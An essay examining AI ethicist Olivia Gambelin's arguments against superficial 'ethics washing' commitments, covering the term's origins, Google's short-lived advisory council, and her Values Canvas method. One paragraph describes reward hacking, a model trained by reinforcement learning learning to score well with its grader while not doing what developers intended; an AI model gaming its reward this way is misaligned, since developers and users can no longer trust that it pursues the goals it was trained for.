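# Olivia Gambelin on ethics washing and superficial responsible AI commitments

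## Ethics washing and Gambelin's work in AI ethics

Olivia Gambelin is an artificial intelligence (AI) ethicist who founded the consultancy Ethical Intelligence and wrote *Responsible AI* (2024), a strategy book for business leaders. Much of her work concerns companies that publish AI principles, such as fairness or privacy, without changing what they build, a problem that became familiar in the technology industry in the late 2010s. She holds that a value has little effect as a slogan and starts to matter once people in the company have defined it well enough to use in decisions.

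Critics of the industry use the term "ethics washing" for presenting an organisation as more ethical than its conduct warrants, through statements, boards or programmes that have little effect on decisions. Gambelin rarely uses the phrase, but she did in 4TU.Ethics' *Interview with Olivia Gambelin, CEO of Ethical Intelligence* (2023), when the interviewer asked whether a client might misuse outside ethics advice. Most links between her work and the term are inferences from her wider argument about values.

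### Where the term comes from

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt (2026) traces the term "ethics washing" back through "greenwashing" to "whitewashing". He describes an ethics washer as appearing to take some worry about AI seriously, then disposing of it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a British stamp of product quality). He compares this to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

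*Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, by Obradovich, Powers and colleagues, describes how polluting companies answered their critics in the late 1960s and early 1970s with large advertising campaigns, posing as friends of the earth. It suggests that technology companies might have been doing something similar in 2018, and proposes the word "machinewashing" for it. That year Google had posted seven AI principles, the first of them "Be Socially Beneficial". Microsoft had published a book calling for human-centred AI, and the German software company SAP had an ethics panel that included a theologian. These examples are good evidence that companies were making announcements, but they don't show whether their engineers worked differently afterwards.

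The term "ethics-washing" entered the scholarly literature in the same year. Wagner (2018) used it in the subtitle of *Ethics as an escape from regulation* and credited a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner argued that companies and governments were turning to ethics as an "easy" or "soft" alternative to regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had been transferred without a legal basis.

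Wagner also offered a test. An ethics initiative deserves to be taken seriously, on his account, only if it meets six minimum conditions:

- It involves outside stakeholders early and regularly.
- It provides for independent external oversight.
- It makes clear how and why people reached their decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those over others.
- It does not put ethics in the place of fundamental or human rights.
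- It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Floridi (2019) reported in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* that more than 70 sets of recommendations on the ethics of AI had appeared in the two years to May 2019. He preferred the term "ethics bluewashing" for ethics washing, and defined it as making unsubstantiated or misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, "in order to appear more digitally ethical than one is". It often costs a fraction of what fixing the underlying problem would. It also combines easily with what he called ethics shopping, in which a company picks from the many principles those that already fit its behaviour, so that it can follow them without changing anything. Floridi treated the use of ethics to delay or replace legislation as a separate malpractice, ethics lobbying, whereas Wagner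 saw it as close to the core of ethics washing.

Critics have also applied the charge of ethics washing beyond companies. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made it against the group's own guidelines in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned of the opposite error, where critics grow so used to hollow corporate ethics that they dismiss ethical argument about technology altogether.

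These writers do not quite agree on whether ethics washing has to be deliberate. In O'Brien and Lerman's Associated Press article *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, Wagner called it "an attempt to pretend like you're doing ethical things", which makes it a kind of dishonesty. Floridi's definition also includes a purpose. But MIT Technology Review's *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019) described a trap in which superficial promises replace genuine action, and a company can fall into a trap without meaning to. The magazine reported that many guidelines were vague and hard to implement, and that few companies could show tangible changes in how they evaluated and approved products.

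A definition based on conduct covers both deliberate and accidental ethics washing. It is also more practical, because outsiders can sometimes see what a company does but can hardly ever see what its managers intend. The two cases still call for different remedies. If a company publishes principles to keep legislators away, better staff training will not fix the problem, because the principles already serve the company's purpose. Better management might help a good deal where managers mean what they wrote but have never given the engineers the time or authority to act on it.

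Gambelin's work focuses on people who sincerely try to act ethically but fail. In the podcast interview *Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin* (Byford and Gambelin, 2024), she and Byford agreed that well-intentioned people can still do badly, and Gambelin explained that such people lack the foundations to act on their intentions. She said that anyone could corrupt her process, as they could any process, but that she does not write for people with ill intentions and considers catching them a job for regulators and nonprofits.

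### Google's advisory council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) became the standard example of ethics washing in AI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019, nine months after the company published its AI principles. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider some of the hardest questions raised by those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight outside members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, and Floridi, whose paper on bluewashing came out two months later. The council would meet four times during 2019, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. Walker did not mention the council having any power to stop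 or alter a project.

Disputes over its membership ended the council. Acquisti declined his seat within days. On 1 April, a group of employees published an open letter against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported. According to O'Brien and Lerman, more than 2,400 employees signed a petition for her removal. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council, saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

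The protest explains why the council ended, but it has little to do with whether the council was for show. Google could have appointed eight members whom nobody objected to and still ignored them. The more telling criticisms concerned the council's design. Several appear in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, which asked a dozen or so specialists what had gone wrong. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could affect such fast-moving research and products. Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, wanted a group with the authority to refuse projects. The philosopher Evan Selinger criticised the principles behind the council, which he thought lacked a well-defined means of enforcement and were flexible enough to let Google avoid any choice that required a sacrifice. Anna Jobin, a researcher in Zurich, came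 closest to the position Gambelin would later take. She urged Google to stop treating ethics as a "PR game" and embed it in business practices and processes.

Not everyone thought the council was a sham. Bryson, who had meant to stay on it, told O'Brien and Lerman that she did not think Google was "that stupid". She thought the company was really concerned about liability and needed to show that it had tried to build its products properly. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, considered such efforts a positive step overall, but added that the test would be how they were implemented.

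ATEAC ended after nine days, before it could begin its work. There is no record of Google taking or ignoring its advice, so the episode cannot show what the company intended. But the council had no veto, was to meet quarterly, and Google could close it at will. It would have had trouble changing a product decision even if everyone at Google had been sincere.

### Gambelin and Ethical Intelligence

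Gambelin was a master's student in Edinburgh that spring. She had started university in physics, and in Pondering AI's *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin* she recalled that an adviser noticed how much she liked theory and suggested a logic course, which led her to philosophy. Built In's profile, *Olivia Gambelin*, lists degrees or study at Baylor University in Texas and the University of Edinburgh. She completed an MSc in Philosophy at Edinburgh in 2019.

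Gambelin's consultancy, Ethical Intelligence, grew out of the Beneficial AI Society, a student club she co-founded in 2018 that met weekly in a pub to talk about AI ethics. The organisers eventually noticed that businesses were taking an interest. Gambelin told Kelly (2019), in *New Edinburgh Consultancy Looks to Shake Up AI Ethics*, that there was a large demand for this kind of expertise and a large supply of it, "but there's nobody in the middle". She and Anna van Oosterzee, a fellow Edinburgh student, launched the firm in August 2019 to connect the two. Rather than writing software, it brought together specialists from several fields and sold their advice.

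University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy graduates launch tech ethics consultancy* describes the consultancy's early work. The founders had a team of 15 experts. According to van Oosterzee, they started from a client's internal values, put together a research team, and produced documents such as risk analyses and protocols. They had written a charter on the ethical use of data for a childhood obesity project involving the Scottish Government and Unicef, and had advised the investment firm Franklin Templeton on how it partners with other companies. The university was not a neutral source, since it gave the consultancy office space and helped it find funding. It was also too early to say what clients would do with the advice, as the founders were still about to fly to California to help Franklin Templeton carry out their recommendations.

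In November 2022, Gambelin told 4TU.Ethics that she had found "a huge gap in the market for practical ethics solutions", with plenty of talk about ethics but no clear direction on how to design technology ethically or reduce the harm it does. Her diagnosis overlaps with the critics' complaint about vague guidelines, but she describes a business opportunity rather than making an accusation. By then her network had grown to 79 professionals, and the firm had begun selling client companies access to a panel of them, the EI Ethics Board.

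Gambelin told Byford that she wrote the book as a manual because clients kept asking her what they were missing and where they should start. Its main readers are business leaders who feel they have to adopt AI and are somewhat afraid of it. She summed it up as "a strategy book for good business in AI". The description doesn't mention ethics, which is consistent with how she uses her terms.

### AI ethics and responsible AI

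Gambelin distinguishes between "AI ethics" and "responsible AI", terms that many people use interchangeably. In an interview that the investment firm William Blair (2024) released that March, she described AI ethics as the practice of putting human values into technology. She thinks of it as design work, in which an ethicist asks whether a system's makers need to protect a value or build towards it. She uses "responsible AI" as a broader term that covers AI ethics, regulation, governance and safety, and has more to do with how a company runs its AI development than with the features of a particular system.

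Nine months later, she went further with Byford, saying that responsible AI is good business practice and that a company can do it "without ever touching ethics". A company can also fail badly with AI without harming the public, by disrupting its own workflows or spending money on systems that never reach production. Every company using AI needs the business practices that prevent such failures. Only some will go on to AI ethics, which begins when a company works with specific principles such as transparency, or with human values such as empathy.

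Suppose a bank buys a model to screen loan applications, trains its staff, tests that the model works, and puts a manager in charge of fixing failures. Gambelin would already call this responsible AI. The bank starts doing AI ethics when someone asks what fairness to the applicants requires and the bank designs or uses the model accordingly.

Gambelin told William Blair that this split is commonly accepted. Byford, who has interviewed people in the field for years, does the reverse and treats responsible AI as part of AI ethics. He recalled that people in the field first called themselves AI ethicists, and suggested that the term "responsible AI" emerged because people are sometimes averse to the word "ethics". "Always," Gambelin replied. So the ordering is less settled than she suggested, and the newer term may appeal to people partly because it sounds less demanding.

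She uses that appeal in her consulting. When a client is stuck on an ethical dilemma, she moves the conversation to business practice, gets the foundations in place, and relies on them to support the ethical decision later. This sounds like a sensible way to get frightened managers to act, but a company that has become comfortable with the business practices may never return to the dilemma.

Her boundary between responsible AI and AI ethics is not entirely clear either. In the same conversation, she described responsible AI as making AI that does not fall apart or mess up parts of society, and most people would consider avoiding damage to society an ethical aim. Her book's subtitle, *Implement an Ethical Approach in Your Organization*, also joins the two practices.

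Even so, the distinction matters for ethics washing. If responsible AI can be done without ethics, then a company that advertises a responsible AI programme is claiming, in Gambelin's terms, to be well run rather than ethical. Customers and legislators are unlikely to hear it that way, since "responsible" is a word of moral praise in ordinary English, so the company can be praised without having chosen any values to be judged by.

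## Why Gambelin says published principles are not enough

Gambelin set out most of her case against slogans on a March 2025 episode of Pondering AI, Kimberly Nevala's podcast. She was answering questions rather than writing a proof, so the steps came in no particular order, but they add up to an argument:

1. A short statement of a value helps with only a few of the decisions that involve it.
2. Colleagues who name the same value often do different things in its name.
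3. Most ethical failures in AI begin with the people who build a system and the way they work, and few begin with the model itself.

If all three are true, a stated value shapes a product only once people use it to make decisions about that product. The argument applies to sincere companies as much as to cynical ones and does not depend on accusing anyone of ethics washing. That term does not appear in *1 Reason Why You Shouldn't Invest in Responsible AI* (2024), an extract from her book *Responsible AI*, or in the fourteen chapter titles listed on the book's page at Perlego, an e-book service.

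### Slogans and hard cases

Gambelin's example is privacy. A company writes the word on a wall and adds a sentence such as "we don't steal your data", which she told Pondering AI covers "maybe 5% of the cases" its staff will meet. The figure is a rhetorical estimate, not a measurement. Suppose a company makes a running app. Its engineers have to decide how long to keep a user's routes after she closes her account, and whether the app may guess from a change in her running that she is pregnant. Few people would call either practice theft, so the slogan doesn't help the engineers decide.

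As a quick check, Gambelin suggests that a sentence someone would proudly shout from a rooftop is probably a rallying call rather than a definition. A definition has enough detail for people to consult it in different situations.

She also thinks that a shallow grasp of a value leads to shallow products, because developers can only design for as much of the value as they understand. Developers who want an AI system to reflect curiosity might build a recommender that suggests random subjects. She says this captures only the surface of curiosity, since a curious person also has to be comfortable with uncertainty and willing to take risks, and may want to study one subject in great depth.

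Nevala added, and Gambelin agreed, that companies' lists look alike and that anyone could probably guess most of the top four or five entries for any company. A customer can therefore learn very little about a company from its list. The similarity reflects less badly on the companies than it might seem to, since most hospitals would list patient safety and nobody thinks worse of them for it.

Slogans still have some value. The few cases a slogan covers may include the worst ones, and a company that really never took data without permission would be better than some. People also remember short rules, while a clever lawyer can find gaps in long ones. But the running app's engineers still have to decide about the routes, so a company should probably keep the short rule and write longer guidance underneath it.

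### Colleagues who disagree without knowing it

Gambelin says she has often gone into teams, large and small, where everyone assures her that they do responsible AI and care about values. They may even name the same values. But when she asks how those values work in practice, each person gives a different answer, to the others' surprise. Sometimes one of them has spent six months looking for a solution that a colleague has had for a year. So the company can lose time and money and treat its customers inconsistently.

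In *Probability & moral responsibility with Olivia Gambelin*, Byford and Gambelin (2020) discussed a conference that February where the speaker before Gambelin announced that his organisation had ethics in its technology. Gambelin then asked the audience of 100 to 150 people what ethics was, and nobody raised a hand. She took this as a sign that "ethics" had become a bit of a buzzword. This is weak evidence, since people rarely volunteer to define a difficult word in front of a crowd, and even moral philosophers would not all give the same definition.

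In the same interview, Gambelin gives a better illustration from her student society in Edinburgh. One evening the members argued over where the value in personal data comes from. The computer scientists held that it comes from combining many people's records and drawing insights from them. The philosophers and others from the humanities thought each person's data was already valuable on its own. Gambelin saw that this disagreement mattered for privacy. A programmer who thinks a single record is worthless may see no harm in collecting the time at which someone brushes their teeth, perhaps to help dentists schedule appointments. The person whose data is collected may not want anyone to know, yet both they and the programmer could sincerely say that they value privacy.

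A payroll team and an advertising team handle different data and ought to protect it differently, and Gambelin wants the meaning of a value to vary with the product. Such differences become a problem when colleagues don't know about them, because then nobody has chosen them or can defend them. This is also why she objects to managers who say "we do ethics. We're good people", as she put it in her 2024 conversation with Byford. She thought a company could pick an unsuitable value even after careful work, but considered it a bigger mistake to start without naming any.

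Her evidence is all anecdotal, and most of the teams she meets have called in an ethicist. Those teams may be more confused than average, or more willing to admit their confusion.

### Are the failures really human?

Gambelin told Nevala that the challenges with AI are human ones "9 times out of 10". She compared the technology to the tip of an iceberg, with the company's people, decisions and procedures underneath. She said a team can work with any model architecture and any data set, and that such technical choices very rarely have the large ethical consequences. ITSPmagazine's *A conversation with Olivia Gambelin, founder and CEO of Ethical Intelligence* summarises another interview, similarly stating that the market stresses technical solutions to ethical problems while the core issues are often cultural.

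Organisational obstacles are common. Built In printed survey figures from MIT Sloan and Boston Consulting Group alongside Gambelin's extract. Of those surveyed, 53 per cent said staff lacked training in responsible AI, 54 per cent had difficulty finding experts, and 43 per cent said senior leaders did not make it a priority. But the figures don't show how often these obstacles led to harm, or how that compares with the harm from technical faults. "9 times out of 10" is another estimate from experience.

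Gambelin's claim that the data set is rarely decisive also depends on what counts as a human failure. Suppose a hiring model rejects good candidates because the people who labelled its training data were biased. This looks like a problem with the data set, but Gambelin said in her interview with William Blair that developers should know by now to check how their data was labelled, so she would presumably blame whoever failed to check. That is reasonable, but people choose every data set and every architecture. If each bad choice counts as a human failure, her claim is true whatever happens, and a manager can't use it to decide where to look.

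Her account still doesn't explain some failures well. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that a grader scores highly, and the model can learn to produce outputs that score well instead of doing what its developers wanted. A company could define honesty carefully, train its staff and get everyone to agree, and still end up with a model that optimizes for something else. Its staff would have to test the model to find this out, which is technical work.

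So the third premise, as she states it, is the weakest of the three. A more modest version of her conclusion still holds. Good organisation is necessary, though not enough, because somebody needs the authority and time to look for even a technical fault and then act on it.

### The Like button

Gambelin uses Facebook's Like button as an example of missing organisation. She told William Blair that Facebook released it without a proper way to take in research on the button's effects and feed that research back into the product's design. By the time the harms were well known, people had built their habits around likes. She said Instagram, which belongs to the same company, had been testing ways to hide the counts for at least five years, but engagement fell whenever it did. She doesn't object to a company moving fast as long as it admits what it broke and repairs it while it still can.

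Her example is better without her claim that suicide rates doubled or tripled in the year after the button's release and that researchers traced the rise to the button. She gave no source, and the national rate in the United States rose by only a few per cent between 2009, the year of the release, and 2010.

Gambelin's last point is about feedback loops, by which she means talking to users and to experts in the field a product is for. A company designing software for nurse practitioners has to ask them what they need, she said, but companies often forget to. Without this feedback, a value can influence the first design and nothing afterwards, even when there is evidence that the product undermines it.

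But by her own account, Instagram had the evidence from testing the change, and the fall in engagement seems to have mattered more to the company than the harm. Better information would not have settled the matter, because someone senior would still have had to accept lower engagement. A feedback loop only helps a company that is willing to act on what it learns. Gambelin comes close to this point elsewhere in the interview, when she says that the industry measures success by things like short-term revenue and growth in numbers, which are not what society wants from it.

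### Blame and the fear of getting it wrong

Gambelin thinks that much of the technology industry developed by shifting responsibility to others. A startup publishes disclaimers, and when something goes wrong, it blames its users or whoever misused the product. People inside an organisation can do the same to one another. Before her master's degree, Gambelin was a researcher in Brussels and attended data privacy conferences where speakers kept saying "we need ethics". She told Byford in 2020 that when she asked what they meant, she was always told that management handled it, but she never found the managers who did.

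A company that states a responsible AI policy gives up some of this cover, because it accepts responsibility for what it has built. Many companies find that frightening. Gambelin says managers now better understand that decisions about values can have enormous effects, and this has made them less comfortable making any. They have watched AI scandals in the news and feel they must get everything right from the start, but they don't start because they don't know how to do that.

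This is almost the opposite of ethics washing, since a frightened company may claim nothing. The same fear could also produce slogans, though Gambelin does not say so. Nearly any company can keep a promise not to steal data, but a detailed commitment on privacy would give customers and journalists many more ways to catch the company breaking it, so a cautious lawyer might well prefer the slogan.

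She told a story she had heard about a company buying software to show how a vendor can lose a sale by withholding its responsible AI policy. The buyer had found a vendor that met all its needs, and near the end of the process it asked to see the policy. The vendor replied that this was proprietary knowledge. The buyer wondered what the vendor was hiding and went to another supplier.

The story is evidence that published commitments have some value. The vendor lost a sale because it had no published policy, and if it had shared one, the buyer could have held the vendor to it later. But the buyer was reacting to the secrecy. In Gambelin's account, nobody looked at how the vendor built its software. A vendor with an attractive but hollow policy might have won the contract, so buyers who ask only whether a policy exists reward ethics washing.

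Aubrey Blanche, another practitioner, says in The Ethics Centre's *Meet Aubrey Blanche* that she wants enterprises to refuse vendors that cannot show what they have invested in making their products safe. Two years of test results would be much harder for a vendor to produce than a policy, which it can write in an afternoon. Blanche also thinks that people are tired of hearing companies say "We're committed to…" and that businesses should be more specific.

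Gambelin also does not accept that a company can blame its AI system. She told William Blair that courts cannot prosecute software, so blame has to fall on a person or a company, although she admitted that people still argue over which. She added that developers are running out of time to plead ignorance, because researchers now understand many of the ways these systems fail.

That resembles the argument of her master's research on self-driving cars, which she explained to Byford in 2020. Engineers kept telling her that nobody needed to work out who is to blame when such a car kills someone, because the cars would become so good that any crash would be a freak accident. She called this the "probability intuition" and argued against it, saying that blame for each crash goes up as crashes become rarer. People tend to blame a criminal less if he comes from a broken home and has a long record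 than if he has every advantage and commits the crime out of boredom, since then he should have known better. By the same reasoning, they will forgive an experimental car for a crash more readily than a car that almost never crashes.

The analogy is loose. A hard upbringing excuses someone partly because he did not choose it, whereas a manufacturer chooses when to put a car on the road. The total blame could also fall if crashes become rare quickly enough. But the central idea seems right, and it applies to companies that publish principles. A company that has publicly committed to fairness has shown that it knows fairness matters, so it will find it harder to say afterwards that nobody thought of it.

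### How far to take the criticism

Luke Munn goes further than Gambelin in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022). He calls AI principles meaningless because people contest them and cannot easily apply them. He also calls them isolated, because the industry and the education system around them largely ignore ethics, and toothless, because nothing happens to companies that break them. Gambelin would accept much of the first two complaints, and her remedy is to define the values better and train people. Munn doubts that this will be enough. He argues that turning a complex social idea into rules for a technical system is hard even for those who try, and that the effort draws money and people away from more useful work, such as auditing.

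The disagreement is largely about consequences. If a company faces none for breaking a principle, it can define that principle very well and still set it aside whenever following it becomes expensive. The Instagram example supports Munn's view. The vendor story is a little more encouraging because a customer did impose a consequence, though only for refusing to publish.

Bietti, by contrast, warns against "ethics bashing". For her, ethics is a form of inquiry, not just the boards and voluntary codes that companies set up. People can use it to examine those arrangements and compare them with the alternatives, including regulation. Gambelin agrees that ethical reasoning is worth doing and that companies do it badly. But Bietti also objects to treating ethics as a mere instrument, and Gambelin often presents values as a route to better products. Gambelin told Nevala that she puts values on the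 same level as business objectives, which leaves open what a company should do when the two conflict.

Careful definition is also limited because a company can define a bad value precisely and apply it consistently. The technologist Robin Berjon points out that most of the misery in human history came from well-meaning people who acted on values they believed to be moral. In the 2024 conversation with Byford, Gambelin said companies should test their definitions on people outside the company as well as inside. This makes such mistakes less likely, though how much it helps depends on whom companies ask and whether they listen.

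Harcourt turns the criticism on the critics. He coined the term "us-washing" for treating AI as the villain and ourselves as innocent, when whatever is bad in AI is our own badness. He remembers a notice taped to the back of a railway station's cash register that told staff to smile when giving change. He suggests that if we order workers to smile, we should not be surprised when we build chatbots that pretend to commiserate. He includes consumers in this criticism because they enjoy being served this way and did so long before AI.

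Gambelin agrees with Harcourt that AI is "usually a human story", but she focuses mostly on employees and managers. She complains that companies push responsibility onto users, while Harcourt wants users to accept some of it. A company could misuse his point by saying that it only gave people what they wanted. But even if people like being flattered by a machine, the company chose to build one that flatters them and could have built something else.

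## How she proposes to build values into a company's work

Gambelin's method begins with choosing values and ends with changing how a company trains and rewards its staff, reviews its work and designs its products. *Responsible AI* follows roughly the same order, judging by the chapter list at Perlego. The first part covers finding and defining values, the second introduces a planning template called the Values Canvas, and the third covers strategy and who in the company should carry it out.

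She sells a version of this sequence to clients. *Packaged Services*, a page advertising her consulting, describes a programme that takes three to twelve months, depending on the company's size. It starts with the client's core values and how they fit its business objectives. Gambelin then compares the company's procedures and culture with the Canvas to see what already exists, what needs revising and what is missing. The last phase produces a roadmap for building the missing parts.

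In her 2024 conversation with Byford, Gambelin described the early steps as selecting values, defining them, and testing them inside and outside the company, but she did not describe a test in detail. A company could start by giving several employees the same difficult case and asking each one separately what the definition requires. If their answers differ, the definition is still too vague. The company could then put the case to customers, who may object to an answer that all the employees agreed on.

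### A living definition of agency

On Pondering AI, Gambelin gave the example of a banking app designed around human agency, by which she means people's control over their money, data and information. She offered two ideas for the product itself, one to protect agency and one to promote it. The bank's slogan, rules, staff and mistakes were added for illustration.

Suppose the bank advertises the app with the slogan "You're in control of your money". Developers can't tell from this whether they may switch on a savings feature by default, or how easy it should be to abandon a loan application halfway through. Gambelin would have the bank write a definition that its staff can consult in cases like these.

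She recommends writing it in layers, especially in larger companies. The whole company shares a root definition, each business unit adapts it to its own work, and each product team adapts it again. Every layer has to point back to the root. At the bank, the layers might look like this:

- For the whole company: customers make the decisions about their money and data, understand what they are agreeing to, and can change their minds.
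- For the lending unit: staff state the full cost of a loan before asking the customer to accept it, and never treat silence as consent.
- For the app: every automatic feature is off until the customer turns it on, and turning it off takes no more steps than turning it on.

The app's developers now have an answer about the savings feature. The rule about loan costs is of little use to them, but the lending staff need it. Gambelin wants people to feel that the definition was written for their work.

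She calls a definition "living" if the company changes it as it learns, such as when a case falls outside the definition, following it does harm, or the results are not quite what the company wanted. Gambelin calls this kind of learning "moral maturity" and compares it to an algorithm that takes in input and adapts its output.

A customer who gambles too much might ask his bank to block payments to betting sites, then try to lift the block in the app at two in the morning a week later. The bank's rules let customers change their minds and require features to be easy to turn off, so the app should let him. But he asked for the block because he expected to want to lift it. The bank could revise the app's definition to let customers make a limit hard to undo, perhaps with a two-day wait. This arguably respects his agency better than the old rule, but the people who wrote that rule could easily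 have missed it.

The same flexibility lets a company weaken a value when it becomes expensive. If the lending unit misses its targets, its managers could move the full cost of a loan into a linked document and call this a revision. Wagner's conditions for taking an ethics initiative seriously included a stable list of standards, which is harder to maintain when definitions keep changing. Nevala compared the problem to case law, where past cases show how people have interpreted a written law. The bank could similarly record each change with the case that prompted it, the reasons for it and the names of those who approved it, so that staff could tell the gambling revision from the lending one.

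### The Values Canvas

Gambelin modelled the Canvas on the Business Model Canvas, a template of nine areas for an entrepreneur to consider when starting a company. Hers also has nine elements, three under each of three pillars. Her page *Values Canvas* explains that the people pillar covers who builds or uses the AI, the process pillar covers how they do it, and the technology pillar covers what they build or use. Each element stands for a need the company must meet. A company can use the template to plan a new programme or to document what it already does. Gambelin told Nevala that a company that finds about half of the elements missing knows where to spend the next quarter's budget.

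The elements of the people pillar are educate, motivate and communicate. Education means training people in what the values mean at their own company. Without it, a developer at the bank might think agency just means adding a settings page.

Motivation means giving people a reason to use what they have learned. Gambelin expects staff to ignore a cumbersome framework that adds to a crammed schedule. She wants companies to design their key performance indicators (KPIs), the figures they use to judge performance, to reflect their values. If the bank's app team attends a workshop on agency but still earns its bonus by signing customers up for overdrafts, it will probably keep signing them up.

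Communication means colleagues tell one another how they are applying a value. Without it, they duplicate one another's work, as in the teams Gambelin described.

One activity can cover all three elements. Gambelin's example is a quarterly fairness workshop that rewards people for finding new ways to reduce bias and leaves half the time for discussing what everyone has been doing. She expects small companies to combine elements like this because they have less money and fewer staff, while large ones can run more separate programmes.

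Motivation may be the hardest of these to get right. Panelists in a 2025 University of Notre Dame discussion said that governance frameworks were becoming more common but incentives and culture had not caught up. Some companies were experimenting with including responsible AI goals in their leaders' KPIs. But a badly chosen goal can backfire. If the bank rewarded its app team for the number of customers who change their settings, the team could raise that number by choosing bad defaults.

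Gambelin skipped the elements of the process and technology pillars in her conversation with Nevala, but Kogan Page's *The Three Pillars of Responsible AI*, an extract from her book, explains what both pillars require. For process, a company needs workflows, policies and checkpoints that help its trained staff make decisions based on its values. At the bank, the workflow could have developers consider agency when they first sketch a feature, since changing it after it is built is expensive. A written policy would hold all reviewers to the same standard. The checkpoint could be a review before release, where the product manager has to show how a customer would refuse the feature and the reviewer can hold the release. Without that review, a team with a deadline could ignore the workflow and the policy.

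The technology pillar requires AI and data practices that fit the company's values, up-to-date knowledge of responsible AI techniques, and suitable tools. A bank with poor data practices might collect spending records that customers never agreed to share. If its staff had fallen behind on the techniques, they might not think to check whether a chatbot steers people towards the bank's own loans. Even if they suspected it did, they would need testing tools to find out how often. Gambelin applies the same standards to AI that a company buys, because she thinks the company remains accountable for the consequences.

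In the extract, Gambelin warns companies against jumping straight to technical fixes. She thinks they will get a few good results at best, and at worst waste their time and money. This advice is sensible for planning a programme but less so in an emergency. For example, a bank whose chatbot is already misleading customers should switch it off before organising workshops.

### Protecting a value and designing for it

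Gambelin thinks a company can use a value in two ways. To manage risk, it asks how to protect the value and prevent violations. To innovate, it asks how to design for the value, which then guides the product. For example, a team might protect privacy by looking for ways to prevent data leaks, and design for it by asking what would make privacy meaningful to users and building that.

In her banking app example, the developers protect agency by restricting where information can go within the app and how the bank shares it. When they ask how to promote agency instead, they might come up with a nudging system that the customer controls. Customers could discuss their financial health with it almost as if it were another person, while the system stayed locked within their own account. In the illustrative bank's version, customers set a goal, such as saving for a deposit, and choose when the app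 may comment on their spending.

This resembles the research Gambelin described to Nevala as material for her next book. She asks what kind of AI system would help its user to be curious, rather than trying to build a system that is itself curious. Agency suits this approach well, since few customers want their banking app to have more control over their money.

But nudging is an awkward choice of feature. Three months earlier, Byford had used it as an example of a technique that companies can use to manipulate people by gradually changing their behaviour. A bank that profits from overdrafts could build Gambelin's financial adviser and have it suggest borrowing whenever a balance runs low, and to customers it would look much like the honest version. The bank's definition of agency therefore has to cover who sets the adviser's goals and what it may recommend, as well as whether customers can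 turn it off.

Gambelin told William Blair that companies in finance, health and media mostly ask her about risk, while those in creative or less regulated fields more often want an edge over competitors. Her book includes a framework for deciding which of these aims to emphasize for each value, and she expects a mature company to pursue both.

She usually encourages companies to start with risk, which she compares to plugging the holes in a leaking water tank before filling it. A team that thinks only about innovation may miss a new regulation and will keep wondering whether it should be doing the work. Clear limits give the team the confidence to try things. Her advice makes sense for a bank, where a data leak could do customers serious harm, far more than the lack of a clever adviser would.

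Nevala worried that programmes focused only on risk can turn into checklists. Gambelin agreed, and said companies should keep innovation in mind from the start, much as someone washes the dishes knowing that they can watch television afterwards. But risk work, unlike the dishes, is never finished, because new products and laws keep bringing new risks. A company that waited until it had dealt with them all would never get to the design work, so it would do better to reserve some time for design while the risk work continues.

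### Fitting the tools to the company

When Nevala asked which tools help most, Gambelin said it depends on a company's culture and how it already makes decisions. Smaller companies tend towards education, and larger ones towards a framework hosted on governance software, because they have to reach many people. Teams used to deciding things for themselves will get frustrated with a rigid framework and stop using it. Sometimes a company only needs to add a step to a tool it already has. If the bank's developers fill in a form before each release, adding a question about how customers can refuse the feature may achieve more than new software.

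This should make people more likely to use the tools, but any faults in the old process will also affect the new step. If the bank's head of sales overrules reviewers whenever they delay a launch, adding a question to their form will change nothing. Gambelin describes responsible AI as change management involving the whole business, so she does not expect companies to leave everything unchanged. Someone still has to work out which habits to accommodate and which to change.

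That job would probably fall to a senior technical manager. Gambelin told Byford that responsible AI strategy often belongs to the technical heads, such as a chief AI officer or chief technology officer, and that whoever owns the AI strategy should own this too. Such a person has the budget and authority to act. But the arrangement puts the bank's checks under someone whose success may depend on launching AI products.

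### Where the method can fail

Gambelin admits that careful testing makes a badly chosen value less likely but does not rule it out. She described the mistake to Byford as a strategic one, in which the value does not suit the product, the market or society. But a value can suit the market and still be bad for society. If the bank had chosen convenience and defined it as getting money to customers in as few steps as possible, customers might have loved one-tap loans in testing. The harm would have appeared months later among people who could not repay. To catch the problem, the bank would have had to consult debt advisers or people already in arrears.

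Research on a similar tool suggests that companies may not consult so widely. *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions that the non-profit Open Data Institute publishes for data projects. The vast majority had used it only with people inside the organisation running the project.

The study also shows how a company can fill in a template without changing any decisions. Several users said that workshops of one to three hours were too short for a proper assessment, and the people running them often did not know whether anyone had acted afterwards. Nobody had formally evaluated the tool's effects. One user said that it identified possible harms but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". However, two users said it had helped stop projects that were too risky, and others used it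 to brief senior managers or add items to a risk register. Most of those interviewed were champions of the tool, and seven worked for the institute that publishes it, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

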